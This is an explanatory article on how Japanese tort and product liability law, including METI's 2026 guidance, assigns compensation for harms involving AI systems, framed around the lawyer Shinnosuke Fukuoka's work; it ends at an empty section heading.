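# Shinnosuke Fukuoka on Civil and Product Liability for AI Harms in Japan

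## Fukuoka's work and the Japanese law of compensation

Shinnosuke Fukuoka (福岡真之介) is a Japanese lawyer and a partner in the Tokyo office of Nishimura & Asahi. He advises on artificial intelligence and data, has written or edited a series of books about them, and has sat on government committees on AI since 2018. In August 2025, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) convened one of those committees to deal with civil liability for AI, including who must pay compensation when an AI system contributes to harm. Japan has no statute specific to this question. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a framework law without penalties that leaves compensation to the Civil Code and the Product Liability Act of 1994.

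### Practice, books and committees

Fukuoka earned a law degree from the University of Tokyo in 1996 and a master's degree from Duke in 2006, and is licensed in Japan and New York. Much of his practice is unrelated to AI. According to *Shinnosuke Fukuoka*, his profile at the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, he acted for Japan Airlines in its insolvency and on the creditors' side in the cases of the chip maker Elpida, the consumer lender Takefuji and the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox.

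The books are harder to sort because many have several authors. In *利用規約を確認する観点と運用上の留意点* (2025), a talk on the terms of use of AI services, Fukuoka listed seven published between 2018 and 2023. The broadest is *AIの法律* (2020), a 488-page revision of a 2018 volume under a new title. Fukuoka edited it, but the firm gives its English title as *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Hirao, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2020) and presents it as the joint work of eleven lawyers. A passage on tort in the book can be attributed to Fukuoka only if he wrote that chapter.

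The same caution applies to Fukuoka's best-known recent book, *生成AIの法的リスクと対策* (Fukuoka and Matsushita, 2023), which covers generative AI and the infringement of copyright, personal data, portrait rights and trade secrets for business readers. His co-author, Gai Matsushita, is a partner at the same firm who specialises in intellectual property. The expanded edition of December 2025, which the firm calls *Legal Risks and Countermeasures for Generative AI* in English, also covers the risks of automation by AI agents. Judging by its title, the last chapter, on the legal risks that AI providers face, is the closest to liability. The National Diet Library's entry for this edition (Fukuoka and Matsushita, *生成AIの法的リスクと対策 増補改訂版*, 2025) credits both men with the whole book and assigns no chapter to either.

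Fukuoka's solo work is mostly about contracts and governance. The firm presents *The law relating to AI development and points for contract drafting* (2020) as his own book. In a February 2024 lecture, *AIのガバナンス*, Fukuoka (2024) set out eight legal risks of generative AI, including infringing other people's rights, relying on false output and discriminating through biased output. He then described how businesses can control these risks through compliance, internal rules, staff training and contracts, including disclaimers and indemnity clauses. On intellectual property, he concluded that no single tool, such as the Copyright Act, can solve everything and that the various tools need to fit together. In his 2025 talk, aimed at schools, he advised checking whether a provider's terms exclude its liability for damage. Neither lecture analyses tort or product liability. A 2022 textbook on AI ethics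 and a co-authored book on privacy, *Legal Issues in AI Profiling*, are even further from the subject.

Fukuoka's committee work is more closely related to the law of compensation. In 2018 he joined METI's committee on contract guidelines for AI and data, and the Cabinet Office's council on human-centred AI principles. In 2024 he joined the committee behind the government's AI Guidelines for Business, and IPA's *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (2026) still listed him as a member in March 2026. Those guidelines are not legally binding, but they influence what courts and businesses treat as proper care. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿* also lists him as a member of the AI Institutional Study Group, which helped write the February 2025 interim report that led to the AI Promotion Act. He joined the Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI strategy in October 2025, as the firm announced in *Shinnosuke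 Fukuoka appointed as member of the Cabinet Office's Expert Panel* (2025).

METI set up the civil liability group because companies were hesitating to develop and adopt AI when nobody could say who would be responsible after an accident, according to the group's founding paper, *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会の開催について* (2025). The tort scholar Tadashi Otsuka of Waseda University chaired the ten-member group, and Fukuoka and Taichi Kakinuma were the only two members from law firms. The group worked through hypothetical accidents, and METI published the result in April 2026 as *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), provisionally translated as *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026).

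That text is the group's collective work. METI keeps the minutes and meeting papers closed unless the chair decides otherwise, so outsiders cannot tell which positions Fukuoka took or whether the group accepted them. Some footnotes in the guidance report points raised in discussion, without naming the speakers. One such point is that the group should examine whether very accurate AI changes the care a user owes.

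### What a victim has to prove

The general rule, in Article 709 of the Civil Code, is that anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's right or legally protected interest must compensate the resulting loss. Lawyers call such a wrong a tort, and liability for it does not depend on a contract.

In *L’I.A et la responsabilité civile*, the Japanese law professors Murata and Ohsawa (2025) discussed an AI system that controls irrigation on a large farm, misreads the soil-moisture sensors and floods several fields. Suppose the water also ruins a neighbour's crops, and the neighbour sues the farm.

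The neighbour must first show intent or negligence. Intent means that the farm knew of the harmful result and accepted it, which is unlikely with a malfunction. Negligence is the failure to take the steps a person in that position should have taken to avoid a foreseeable harm. Until about the 1960s or 1970s, most Japanese scholars understood negligence as an inattentive state of mind, but the majority now looks at conduct, as Murata and Ohsawa explain. The neighbour therefore has to prove that the farm could have foreseen a flood and failed to take a precaution it owed, but not that anybody was inattentive. The care required depends on the size of the danger, the importance of the interest at stake and the ordinary competence of people in that line of work.

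The next requirement is an infringed right or interest. This is easy to show for ruined crops, which are property, but harder for other kinds of harm. Over time, the Supreme Court has recognised several interests that no statute clearly describes. Murata and Ohsawa nevertheless find the position on algorithmic discrimination unclear, because it is uncertain whether the interest infringed is equal treatment, reputation, or the sense of honour.

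The neighbour must also prove loss, and a causal link between the negligence and the infringement. To establish causation, the neighbour must show that the harm would not have happened without the negligent act, and that it is the kind of harm that ordinarily follows from such an act. For the second requirement, courts borrow Article 416, a provision on breach of contract that depends partly on what the parties foresaw. Many scholars object that a test of foresight suits two parties who have dealt with each other but fits badly with a sudden accident between strangers. Most scholars also treat causation as all or nothing, so a judge cannot simply find that the AI was 30% of the cause and award 30% of the loss.

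The victim must prove all of this. In a guide to Japanese AI law in *Artificial Intelligence*, Tanaka, Wachi and colleagues (2025) expect proof of negligence by AI developers or users to be "extremely onerous", because outsiders cannot easily reconstruct how a system was developed or reached a decision. METI also sees negligence as the main difficulty, and thinks the established approach to the other elements will often apply to AI unchanged.

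Three further articles settle who pays and how much:

- Article 715 makes an employer liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes to a third party in the course of the business, unless the employer took reasonable care in choosing and supervising that employee.
- Article 719 makes people whose wrongful acts together cause one harm each liable for the whole of it, even if they never planned anything together.
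- Article 722 allows a court to reduce the award for the victim's own fault, though in tort, unlike contract, never to nothing.

Anyone who pays more than a fair share under Article 719 has a claim, called recourse, against the others who share responsibility. If one of them is insolvent, the rest bear the loss, not the victim. The AI system itself is never a defendant. Murata and Ohsawa note that one could describe a system's conduct as negligent, now that negligence no longer refers to a state of mind, but a judgment against it would require the law to treat it as a person, and scholars dispute whether that is necessary.

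### Defect in place of negligence

If the irrigation AI came inside a control unit, the neighbour can also seek compensation under the Product Liability Act. The Act covers movable goods, so it applies to AI only when the AI is part of such goods. Under Article 3, a manufacturer or importer must pay when a defect in a product it has delivered harms someone's life, body or property. A defect is a lack of the safety that the product should ordinarily have.

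The neighbour can now argue that the unit was less safe than such a unit ought to be, without showing what the manufacturer's engineers knew or should have anticipated. This is strict liability, which does not depend on proof of negligence, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay. According to METI, the purpose is to lighten the victim's burden of proof.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, and Tanaka and colleagues note that neither the Civil Code nor the Product Liability Act contains a presumption of defect or causation. The claim also cannot be brought against the farm, which only used the unit. To sue the farm, the neighbour would have to return to Article 709 or try Article 717, which covers defects in structures attached to land. Murata and Ohsawa would count the irrigation system as such a structure, in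 which case the possessor would pay, or the owner if the possessor was not at fault.

### Contract between the parties, tort for the stranger

The farm's own claim against its supplier starts with their contract. Article 415 of the Civil Code makes a party that fails to perform its contract liable for damages. On the prevailing view since a 2017 reform of the Code, the breach itself is the ground of liability, and the supplier avoids liability only if the cause lay outside the risks it had taken on, such as force majeure. So if the supplier guaranteed a result and the system did not achieve it, the farm does not have to prove carelessness. If the supplier promised only to use proper means, the dispute is about what role the contract gave the AI.

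The two sides can also agree to extend, limit or waive tort liability between themselves. The disclaimers and indemnities discussed in Fukuoka's lectures do this. A business that signs up for an AI service without reading these clauses may find out after an accident that it has accepted most of the risk.

None of this binds the neighbour, who did not sign a contract. METI calls tort the default rule because it applies whether or not a contract exists, and it is usually the main remedy for an injured outsider. A farm that accepted its supplier's disclaimer could owe the neighbour full compensation and be unable to recover the money from the supplier. Some victims, such as a patient whose doctor misses a cancer after consulting a diagnostic AI, can sue in both contract and tort, since one claim does not necessarily exclude the other.

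### Where AI strains the rules

The most obvious problem is opaque reasoning. If nobody can reconstruct why the system opened the valves, the neighbour will struggle to say which precaution was missing, and a buyer's expert will struggle to identify a defect. However, Tanaka and colleagues mention some decisions in which Japanese courts eased the burden for victims who could not get enough information about a product. It is unclear whether judges will do the same for AI, because Japan has no settled case law on it.

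AI systems also change after delivery, through new data or online updates. Under the Act, a defect must exist when the manufacturer delivers the product. On the general view, a control unit that was safe at delivery is therefore not defective if an update makes it dangerous a year later. Scholars have proposed adapting this rule. Negligence law is better suited to such cases because it can cover conduct over time. Murata and Ohsawa suggest that courts could recognise a duty to keep an AI system updated, because its development continues after launch.

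Several businesses may also be involved in one AI system. A developer may build the model, a provider may turn it into a service, and a user may run it in its own operations. Article 719 imposes joint liability only on those who are each liable in their own right, and Murata and Ohsawa doubt that a place in the supply chain is enough. In 2021 the Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in a case about workers who had handled asbestos products from many makers, some of them unidentified. It held the known makers liable only in proportion to their share of the exposure. The two professors question whether that solution suits AI, because businesses in an AI supply chain work together, while the asbestos makers had acted independently.

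Opacity also makes this worse for defendants. In *AI ネットワークと製造物責任*, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University warned that a device maker that has paid a victim under the Product Liability Act may recover nothing from the supplier of the device's AI, because it cannot prove that the AI was to blame.

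## Negligence and the division of responsibility among developers, providers and users

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and AI makes foreseeability hard to judge. A developer may know that its image-recognition model misses about 2% of objects, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will miss, or why. If one of those misses injures someone, a court has to decide whether that harm was foreseeable.

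### Foreseeing an error that nobody can predict

On one view, a defendant is negligent only if it could have foreseen the specific error. This protects businesses from paying for accidents they could not have prevented, since nobody can design a precaution against a failure they cannot describe. But it would also attach the least legal risk to the models that are least understood.

The other answer is that foreseeing the kind of error is enough. Businesses know that language models invent facts and that screening models can pick up bias, so they can check outputs for these errors without being able to predict each one. But if knowing that AI sometimes makes mistakes counts as foresight, every accident is foreseeable and the requirement no longer limits liability.

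The chemical company Chisso made a similar argument in a Japanese pollution case, claiming it could not have foreseen that its plant at Minamata would produce the mercury compound that poisoned people who ate local fish. In 1973 the Kumamoto District Court rejected this argument, holding that negligence did not require foreseeing the particular substance and that a chemical plant had to use the best available knowledge to investigate whether its waste water was dangerous. In 1978 the Tokyo District Court imposed a comparable duty on drug companies in litigation over SMON, a nerve disease linked to the drug clioquinol. It held that a company could not plead ignorance if proper research would have revealed the danger.

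By analogy, an AI developer that never tested its model could not defend itself by saying it knew of no problem. However, the pollution and drug cases involved death and severe illness, and courts may expect much less investigation of an advertising tool. METI accepts a limited version of the duty to investigate for users. If the AI's output does not show where the risk lies, proper care may include collecting some information in advance. In a footnote, METI cites the view that such a duty should be proportionate when a useful activity carries an abstract danger.

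In one of METI's hypothetical cases, a landlord uses AI to score rental applicants. In one version, the developer knows that the model marks women down without good reason and tells nobody, while one of the landlord's employees has noticed that more women are being rejected. METI thinks both businesses may be negligent, the landlord because it could have asked the developer about bias or had staff make the final decision. In another version, both businesses take care to avoid bias before launch. Later, a community with shared political beliefs settles in one district. Its members change jobs often, and the model, which keeps learning, starts to treat the address itself as a risk. METI considers this extremely hard to foresee, so neither business was negligent at launch. Negligence can begin once the bias becomes recognisable, which may be earlier for the developer because of its expertise.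 A business that did no monitoring may also be negligent.

METI does not choose between the two answers in general, but this duty to monitor is close to a duty to investigate, and it keeps the focus on what people do. According to METI's *第3回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), one participant at the study group's third meeting wanted the text to make clear that liability comes from human conduct around the AI, such as the developer's control and the user's checks, not from the AI's own behaviour.

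There is no known statement by Fukuoka on foreseeability. METI's summaries of the group's meetings list him as present but do not attribute these remarks to anyone. His published work on care is practical advice, mostly for users. *Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI* (Fukuoka and Yamamoto, 2025) recommends that financial institutions assess a model's accuracy and bias before using it, monitor its error rates afterwards, consider human oversight for high-risk uses, and plan for an outside vendor suspending its service. It also suggests sorting risks into types by qualitative judgement, because past data are a poor guide to how likely an AI failure is. A firm that has identified a risk in this way will struggle to argue later that it could not foresee it.

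Fukuoka's 2024 lecture was based on the same idea, that greater risks should be met with stronger measures. Neither text separates the legal duties of developers, providers and users. Fukuoka and Yamamoto warn that AI governance does not guarantee legal compliance.

### How METI divides AI into two classes

METI's guidance interprets existing tort law and creates no new rules, and courts are free to disagree with it. According to METI's *第1回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), one participant at the first meeting objected to calling the text 準則 (rules), because the aim was to apply the existing concepts of negligence and causation without changing them. METI settled on the term 手引き (guide) for the title.

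Compliance or non-compliance with the government's AI Guidelines for Business likewise does not settle whether a business was negligent. But if a business analysed its risks in line with the guidelines and an unusual risk still caused harm, METI would treat the analysis as evidence that the harm was not foreseeable.

METI then divides AI by how people use it. Assistive AI (補助／支援型) supports a human who still makes the judgement, while substitutive AI (依拠／代替型) replaces all or part of that judgement. In April 2026, METI thought most AI was assistive.

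Some AI can only be used to assist a person. A route planner cannot see the road, so the driver must judge whether a lane is safe. The Attorneys Act restricts paid legal services to lawyers, so METI assumes that a legal analysis tool only assists a lawyer. An image generator may produce an image that infringes another person's rights, so a human needs to check for this before using it.

Other AI can count as substitutive if its supplier provides it for that purpose and it meets two requirements:

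- Leaving the judgement to the AI must bring a benefit that would be hard to achieve with human involvement, such as handling a volume of work that people could not manage.
- The AI must be accurate and safe enough, which for now generally means at least as good as a reasonable person doing the same work. A weaker model can qualify if the whole process reaches that level, for example because staff review uncertain cases.

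METI expects the second standard to rise as better systems become common. METI would also weigh the AI's benefits against its risks where human and machine are hard to compare, unless the AI could seriously harm someone's life or health.

### How the duties shift

A user of assistive AI owes the same care as they would without it. One of METI's cases involves a lawyer who relies on precedents that a chatbot invented. The lawyer is probably negligent, because any lawyer would have checked that the precedents existed.

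With substitutive AI, the user must instead build a sound process around the system and run it properly, but does not have to catch every wrong output. METI takes this approach from Supreme Court cases on unauthorised cash machine withdrawals. No bank employee approves such a withdrawal, so in 2003 the court asked whether the bank had taken care to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible when setting up and managing the whole system. Those cases concerned payments under Article 478 of the Civil Code, not tort, and no court has yet confirmed that the same reasoning applies to AI.

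Developers and providers owe a duty of care in how they explain and design the system. For assistive AI, a clear explanation of the limits and risks is usually enough, because METI expects the user to correct mistakes. In 2018 the Fukushima District Court rejected a claim against the makers of a car navigation system that had sent a driver down a narrow road, where trees scratched the car. The driver was in the best position to judge the road. Design matters more when users cannot easily see the risk, as with a biased score. The standard is higher still for substitutive AI, since its output can cause harm directly.

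Some members of the group doubted that users of assistive AI should always owe the same care. METI's *第2回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025) reports an opinion from the first meeting that users may lose their incentive to adopt AI if they carry all the responsibility for the final judgement, so using a highly capable system might justify a lighter duty. A participant at the second meeting added that people pay less attention when they work with advanced AI, according to METI's *第2回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025). The same participant mentioned lawsuits abroad in which a doctor had rejected a correct AI diagnosis and delayed the patient's treatment.

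METI kept its general rule and noted the objection. The objection seems right about how people behave, but a lighter duty for users would leave some victims uncompensated unless developers took on more of the responsibility.

### The missed blade

METI's visual-inspection case is an example of how this works for substitutive AI. A bag manufacturer hires a contractor to X-ray its bags for metal fragments. The contractor uses AI from a separate developer, adjusted to detect about 98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or larger under specific conditions. Staff review images with uncertain AI results. The combined process is more accurate than human inspection alone and takes about half the time. It has no serious misses for three years. In the fourth year, the AI misses a 2 cm box-cutter blade behind a component of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

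The customer can claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act without proving negligence. Whether the contractor was negligent depends first on the class of AI. METI compares the system with a 2014 Tokyo District Court case about human X-ray inspection of bags and other goods. The court held that the inspector had not promised to find every object, but had to be as accurate as a person of average attentiveness, who would find most detectable objects. The AI process exceeds that standard and saves a lot of time, so METI considers it very likely to be substitutive.

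The contractor therefore had to choose sensibly which images went to human review and use experienced reviewers. It also had to check whether the model was getting worse and use past misses to improve it. Not all of these measures are compulsory, but if the contractor took reasonable care over the process, METI would not find it negligent for missing the blade. The developer had to limit misses as far as was reasonable and explain where humans should stay involved. METI thinks the developer is unlikely to be liable if the model met both the human standard and the accuracy agreed with the contractor.

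Foreseeability hardly matters in this case, because everybody knew that a 98% detection rate leaves some misses. The dispute is about whether anyone had a duty to take further precautions. The customer gets compensation from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer may be unable to pass the loss on, because the contract required only "commercially reasonable care and skill". If a similar error happened in a service with no defective product, the victim might recover nothing. The group also warned against generalising from the case, because a contractor that only inspects another company's goods is not held to a particularly high standard of care.

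### Images that resemble a celebrity

In the image-generation case, a clothing company uses AI images in its advertisements. One image closely resembles a celebrity, who claims infringement of the right of publicity, the exclusive right to profit from the commercial appeal of one's own image.

If the company did not notice the resemblance to a nationally famous person, METI thinks it was probably negligent, because a simple check would have revealed it. It may not have been negligent if the person is a performer known only in one region. If the company noticed and used the image anyway, it is liable for an intentional tort. The developer could then be liable for assisting, as a karaoke equipment lessor was in 2001 after failing to check that its customer had a music licence or had applied for one. METI would not hold this developer liable, because the developer trained on about a billion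 images, took steps to prevent copying and had no reports of similar results. If the celebrity complained and the developer carried on as before, negligence would be more likely. A developer that trains a model on labelled celebrity photographs and advertises it as a way to generate celebrities may itself infringe the right.

### Whether the classes work for AI agents

AI agents carry out a series of steps towards a goal, choosing their own sources and tools. METI discusses them only briefly, because methods for governing them are still developing. In its example, a company selling online courses uses an agent for customer support. The company's records list a course as ineligible for a public subsidy. The agent relies instead on general information from the internet and tells a customer that the course qualifies, and the customer enrols.

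METI says such an agent could belong to either class. It passes the necessity test, since it answers far more inquiries than staff could, including at night. Accuracy is harder to establish. The standard is comparatively high because the answer affects a consumer's decision to buy, and a competent employee would presumably have checked the company's records. The company could meet the standard by sending subsidy questions to a person. Otherwise, the agent may count as assistive for these questions, and the company may be negligent for not having enough staff to check its answers.

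So the classes can work for agents, but only if courts apply them to each task rather than to the agent as a whole, because the same agent might be reliable on delivery dates but unreliable on subsidies. This becomes difficult when an agent chooses its own steps, since the company may not know in advance which tasks the agent will perform, let alone how accurately.

Warnings may help the company's defence. METI says that clearly telling customers that an AI wrote the answer, and that it may be wrong, can be an important sign of reasonable care. In their summary of a paper by Japan's Financial Services Agency, Fukuoka and Yamamoto similarly list human oversight or a clear warning as options when generative AI serves customers directly. But a general warning seems a weak defence if the company's own records contradict the answer.

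### Proving negligence and causation

The victim has to prove negligence, but the developer usually holds the test results and logs. A court can order a business to produce documents. If a party to the case refuses, the court may accept the victim's account of what the documents contain, and sometimes the victim's account of the disputed fact itself. A developer that is not a party faces only a fine for refusing, which gives the victim a practical reason to sue the developer as well as the user. The developer can object that the documents contain trade secrets, and the court then weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence.

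Courts can also presume negligence from other facts. In 1996 the Supreme Court did so when a doctor had ignored the precautions in a drug's package insert without a good reason. In a 1994 case about a barrage on the Nagara River, the Gifu District Court required the defendant to show first that the barrage was safe, partly because the defendant held the safety data. METI thinks courts could consider similar presumptions for AI in exceptional cases, for example where life is at stake, but not simply because the system is opaque.

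A victim must also prove that the negligence caused the injury. METI gives the example of an inspection business that should have used a model with 90% accuracy but used one with 70%, which then missed an object. If the better model would have caught everything the worse one caught, then out of 100 objects, the worse model misses 30 and the better one would have prevented 20 of those misses. The victim can then show a two-in-three chance that proper care would have prevented the injury. That may not meet the "high degree of probability" that Japanese courts require, although other evidence could make up the difference.

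Some courts have awarded damages in proportion to probability. In 1994 the Osaka District Court divided certain Minamata claimants into four groups with a 40%, 30%, 20% or 15% probability of having the disease, and reduced their awards accordingly. The same method, applied to the figures above, would give the victim two thirds of the loss. METI regards this approach as limited mainly to pollution cases, but some in the group would not rule it out where statistics are the only evidence.

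### Dividing the loss

METI's cases do not fully settle how developers, providers and users should share a loss. The group did not discuss accidents where all three are separate businesses, or accidents involving open-source AI. It also left claims between businesses mainly to their contracts.

In an invented example, an AI-controlled machine injures a factory visitor, causing 10 million yen in losses. The developer failed to explain a serious limitation, and the factory ignored repeated warning signs. The visitor walked past a barrier and is 20% at fault, which reduces the award to 8 million yen. The court holds the developer and the factory jointly liable, so the visitor can collect the full 8 million yen from either.

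Suppose the factory pays the full 8 million yen, and the court assigns 75% of the responsibility to the developer and 25% to the factory. The factory can claim 6 million yen from the developer in recourse and bears the other 2 million itself. If the developer is insolvent, the factory bears the whole 8 million.

A contract can change this result. Discussing the route-planning case, one member of the group observed that such contracts usually limit the supplier's liability to intent or gross negligence. If such a clause covers the factory's claim and the developer was only ordinarily negligent, the factory again bears the full 8 million yen.

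## Whether software is a product, and what counts as a defect

A victim who cannot prove negligence may still win under the Product Liability Act by proving a defect, but only if the thing that failed was a product. Whether it was a product is often the first point in dispute in AI cases, because a model is software and the Act covers physical goods.

### Why software alone falls outside the Act

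Article 2 defines a product as a manufactured or processed movable. Lawyers take the meaning of "movable" from the Civil Code, which defines a movable as any thing that is not immovable (Article 86) and a thing as a tangible object (Article 85). Hirano adds a legal dictionary's definition of a tangible object as a solid, liquid or gas that takes up space. AI does not take up space, so it is not a thing, and therefore not a movable or a product.

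A machine that contains AI is a movable, and a court can consider the software's behaviour when deciding whether the machine is defective. METI and the legal directory Legal 500 read the Act this way.

Fukuoka has no known signed statement on whether software is a product or what counts as a defect. The 2020 book by Hirao and colleagues is joint work, so it cannot establish his own view.

### The same faulty model in three places

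One of METI's hypothetical cases involves a warehouse robot with a built-in language model that diagnoses faults and shows its advice on a touchscreen. The battery overheats and the robot raises an alarm that prohibits charging. The model wrongly attributes the alarm to a faulty temperature sensor and advises disabling the safeguard. A worker does so, the battery catches fire, and the fire spreads to the warehouse's cargo.

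The robot's maker supplied the model as part of the robot, so the bad diagnosis can be a defect in the robot. METI thinks this may be true even if the model runs on a remote server, because the maker supplied the two as one system and the robot's screen displays the output.

Suppose the warehouse had downloaded the same model from an independent software company, onto a tablet it already owned. The software company delivered a file, which is not a movable. The tablet is a movable, but it worked properly and did not contain the model when it left the factory. On the usual reading of the Act, the warehouse has no product liability claim against either company over the advice. It would have to prove negligence or rely on its contract with the software company. Selling the model inside a device could change this. METI notes that if a separate company made the robot's touchscreen panel with the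 AI in it, that company might be liable for the panel as a product.

In the third case, the worker describes the alarm to an independent cloud chatbot and gets the same advice. The Act does not apply to the chatbot company either, because it has not delivered anything physical. Whether the Act applies depends on whether somebody supplied the model as part of a physical product, not on where the model runs, since the robot's own model could also run on a remote server. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a robot maker that recommends another company's diagnostic service but does not supply it.

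### How safe a fallible system has to be

Courts decide whether a product has the safety it should ordinarily have by considering its characteristics, its foreseeable use, when it was delivered and other circumstances. Lawyers usually distinguish manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design, from design defects and inadequate warnings. Manufacturing defects rarely arise with software because every copy is the same, so disputes about AI mostly concern design and warnings.

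No AI system is right every time, so one error does not prove that the design was bad. METI borrows two tests from the debate about self-driving cars. One compares the product's overall accident rate with that of human operators. The other focuses on the actual accident, for example on whether an ordinary driver would have avoided it.

These tests can give opposite answers. Robots might injure two people per million operating hours while forklifts injure five, but a robot might still hit somebody whom any forklift driver would have seen. That robot would pass the test based on accident rates but fail the one that compares it with a human driver in the same situation.

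METI does not rely on either test alone, because there is still little accident data on warehouse robots and a forklift is a different kind of machine. METI would treat both comparisons as evidence and then consider whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the accident, given the site and the robot's weight, speed and stopping distance. The alternative has to be practical. A robot that keeps stopping because it has so many sensors is not much use, and METI would not expect a design that costs far more than the one the maker and the warehouse agreed on.

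METI applies this to three collisions between a worker and a 300 kg robot that moves at about walking pace:

- A software bug makes the robot underestimate its stopping distance, and it hits a worker who walks into its path. A design defect is very likely, even if accidents at the warehouse have fallen since the robots arrived. Stopping is a basic safety function, and the warehouse could not have planned for its failure.
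- The warehouse ignores the maker's maintenance instructions, dirt builds up on the robot, and it brakes too late. A design defect is unlikely if the robot had some protection against this, such as a system that detects poor sensor performance and warns the user.
- A worker carries a stepladder sideways on one shoulder, and the image-recognition AI does not recognise the silhouette as a person. The worker then suddenly steps in front of the robot, which brakes as designed but cannot stop in time. A design defect is unlikely, because unusual shapes are hard for AI to learn and the braking function was there as a backup.

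METI does not treat the failure to recognize the stepladder as a bug, because nobody can guarantee that image recognition will always work. The maker still has to improve accuracy as far as is reasonable and test the system in realistic conditions. So a company can lawfully sell AI that it knows will make mistakes, but it needs to plan for them.

This makes a design defect resemble negligence, since a careful maker would presumably have chosen the reasonable alternative. Hirano describes the same development in the United States, where courts judge designs by weighing costs against benefits. He thinks "strict liability" is a misleading name for the Japanese Act and prefers 欠陥責任 (defect liability). The victim still doesn't have to prove what the maker could foresee, but the advantage over an ordinary tort claim is smaller than the term "strict liability" suggests.

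Whether a product meets technical standards is relevant to whether it is defective, but does not settle the question. In February 2007, a branch of the Hiroshima District Court held that a child seat meeting the Japanese Industrial Standards could be presumed free of defects in its restraining function, unless there were special circumstances. In November of that year, the Tokyo District Court held that failing to meet such a standard was not in itself a defect.

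METI's conclusions also depend on the setting. The warehouse business should assess workplace risks under safety law, and it controls the site and trains its staff. A robot that moves among children or elderly people may have to be safer than one in a warehouse.

### What a warning can do

A maker has to tell users about the risks it cannot remove. The warnings for the warehouse robot would include the range of its sensors, its stopping distance and the situations in which somebody should press the emergency button. METI suggests that practical explanations, such as the angles at which an obstacle makes stopping difficult, may be more useful than technical detail. A good warning can also help the maker defend its design, because it makes the user better able to prevent an accident.

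A warning may not protect a maker from liability, as the battery fire shows. If the maker supplied the diagnostic model as substitutive AI, a court could compare its advice with an ordinary technician's, and would probably find that the advice to disable the safeguard fell short. If the maker supplied it as assistive AI and explained its limits, METI would not treat the wrong diagnosis as a design defect. But in both cases the robot may be defective if it let any worker switch off the safeguard. This seems a sound basis for liability, because a maker can restrict access to a dangerous setting much more easily than it can guarantee a correct diagnosis. The court may still reduce the award because the warehouse did not train its staff to question the AI.

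### Proving a defect without finding the fault

Japanese courts sometimes presume a defect. The Sendai High Court in 2010 and the Tokyo High Court in 2013 required the claimant to prove only that an abnormality had caused harm during ordinary use. The Tokyo case was about a Self-Defense Forces helicopter whose engine lost power.

METI thinks courts can apply this to autonomous machines, though it may be hard to say what is abnormal in a machine that is meant to vary its behaviour. A robot that makes a sudden, dangerous movement for no reason is an easy case. If several things around the robot may have influenced it, the victim might have to prove that the robot departed from its intended design.

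Hirano also discusses a 2013 American ruling about a Toyota Camry that allegedly accelerated by itself. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, and the experts could not settle the question. The court let the case go to a jury, partly because the car's software did not record its own failures. Hirano warns that makers of AI products could be at the same disadvantage if they cannot rule out the AI as the cause. The ruling does not bind Japanese courts, but it gives makers a good reason to keep logs.

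### Updates and learning after delivery

Courts judge whether a product is defective as of the time of delivery. METI considered how this rule would apply to a robot that was safe when the warehouse received it but got the stopping-distance bug from a later update. The study group was divided on whether the Act applies.

On one view, the bug counts as a defect only if the robot already had a problem at delivery that made an update necessary. This keeps "delivery" close to its Civil Code meaning of handing over a physical object. On the other view, if everybody expected updates from the start, a court can consider their effects up to the last one, because the maker controls the updates and each one in effect delivers new internal workings. METI does not choose between these views, but says a flexible reading is increasingly needed.

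Another suggestion in the group was to treat delivery as continuing as long as the robot is in use. If the robot's accident record showed a safety problem and the maker did not issue an update, the robot would be defective and the victim would not need to prove negligence.

Practising lawyers read the Act more narrowly. Hara and Kobayashi (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, doubt that it covers faulty updates to self-driving cars. Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, conclude that a maker is not liable under the current Act if technology moves on after delivery and the maker fails to provide an update that has become necessary. The victim can still sue for negligence, as METI points out.

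A robot that keeps learning raises a similar problem. If it learns something dangerous from the warehouse's data a year after delivery, it was arguably not defective when it arrived. But the victim could argue that the defect was a design that let the robot learn without adequate limits, and that this design already existed at delivery. The court could accept this argument without reinterpreting "delivery".

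### The defences in Article 4

A maker is not liable if scientific or technical knowledge when it delivered the product was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the knowledge of society as a whole, so a maker cannot rely on its own ignorance. No Japanese court has yet accepted this defence, but METI thinks it could succeed in some cases involving AI.

The defence is unlikely to help with errors of a known type. A maker that has measured how often its model fails to detect people can hardly argue that nobody could have known about those failures. The defence better suits a type of failure that researchers had not yet identified when the robot was delivered.

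The other defence protects component makers that were not negligent, if the defect arose mainly because they followed design instructions from the maker of the finished product. The company that made the robot's touchscreen panel could use this defence if the robot maker had dictated the faulty design. A company that supplied only the model would not need it, because it did not supply a product.

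### Who pays in the end

That exemption for software suppliers causes Hirano's recourse problem, in which a device maker pays the victim but cannot prove that the supplier's AI was to blame. The presumption of defect can make this worse, because the victim can win without identifying the faulty part, but the maker still has to identify it to recover anything. Hirano's example is a self-driving car that exchanges data with roadside equipment. After a crash, the cause could be the car's AI, another part of the car, the roadside equipment or the AI in that equipment.

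Hirano's main concern is deterrence. A supplier that never pays for accidents has less reason to make its AI safer, and its prices do not reflect the harm it causes. Device makers that pay for other companies' mistakes may stop making useful products. He accepts that the result is not necessarily unfair if the maker and the supplier designed the product together.

Device makers can protect themselves to some extent, since they choose their suppliers and can insist on logs, testing rights and an indemnity. This works for a large car company buying a custom system, but a small robot maker using a big AI company's standard service will probably have to accept the terms it is offered.

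### The European alternative

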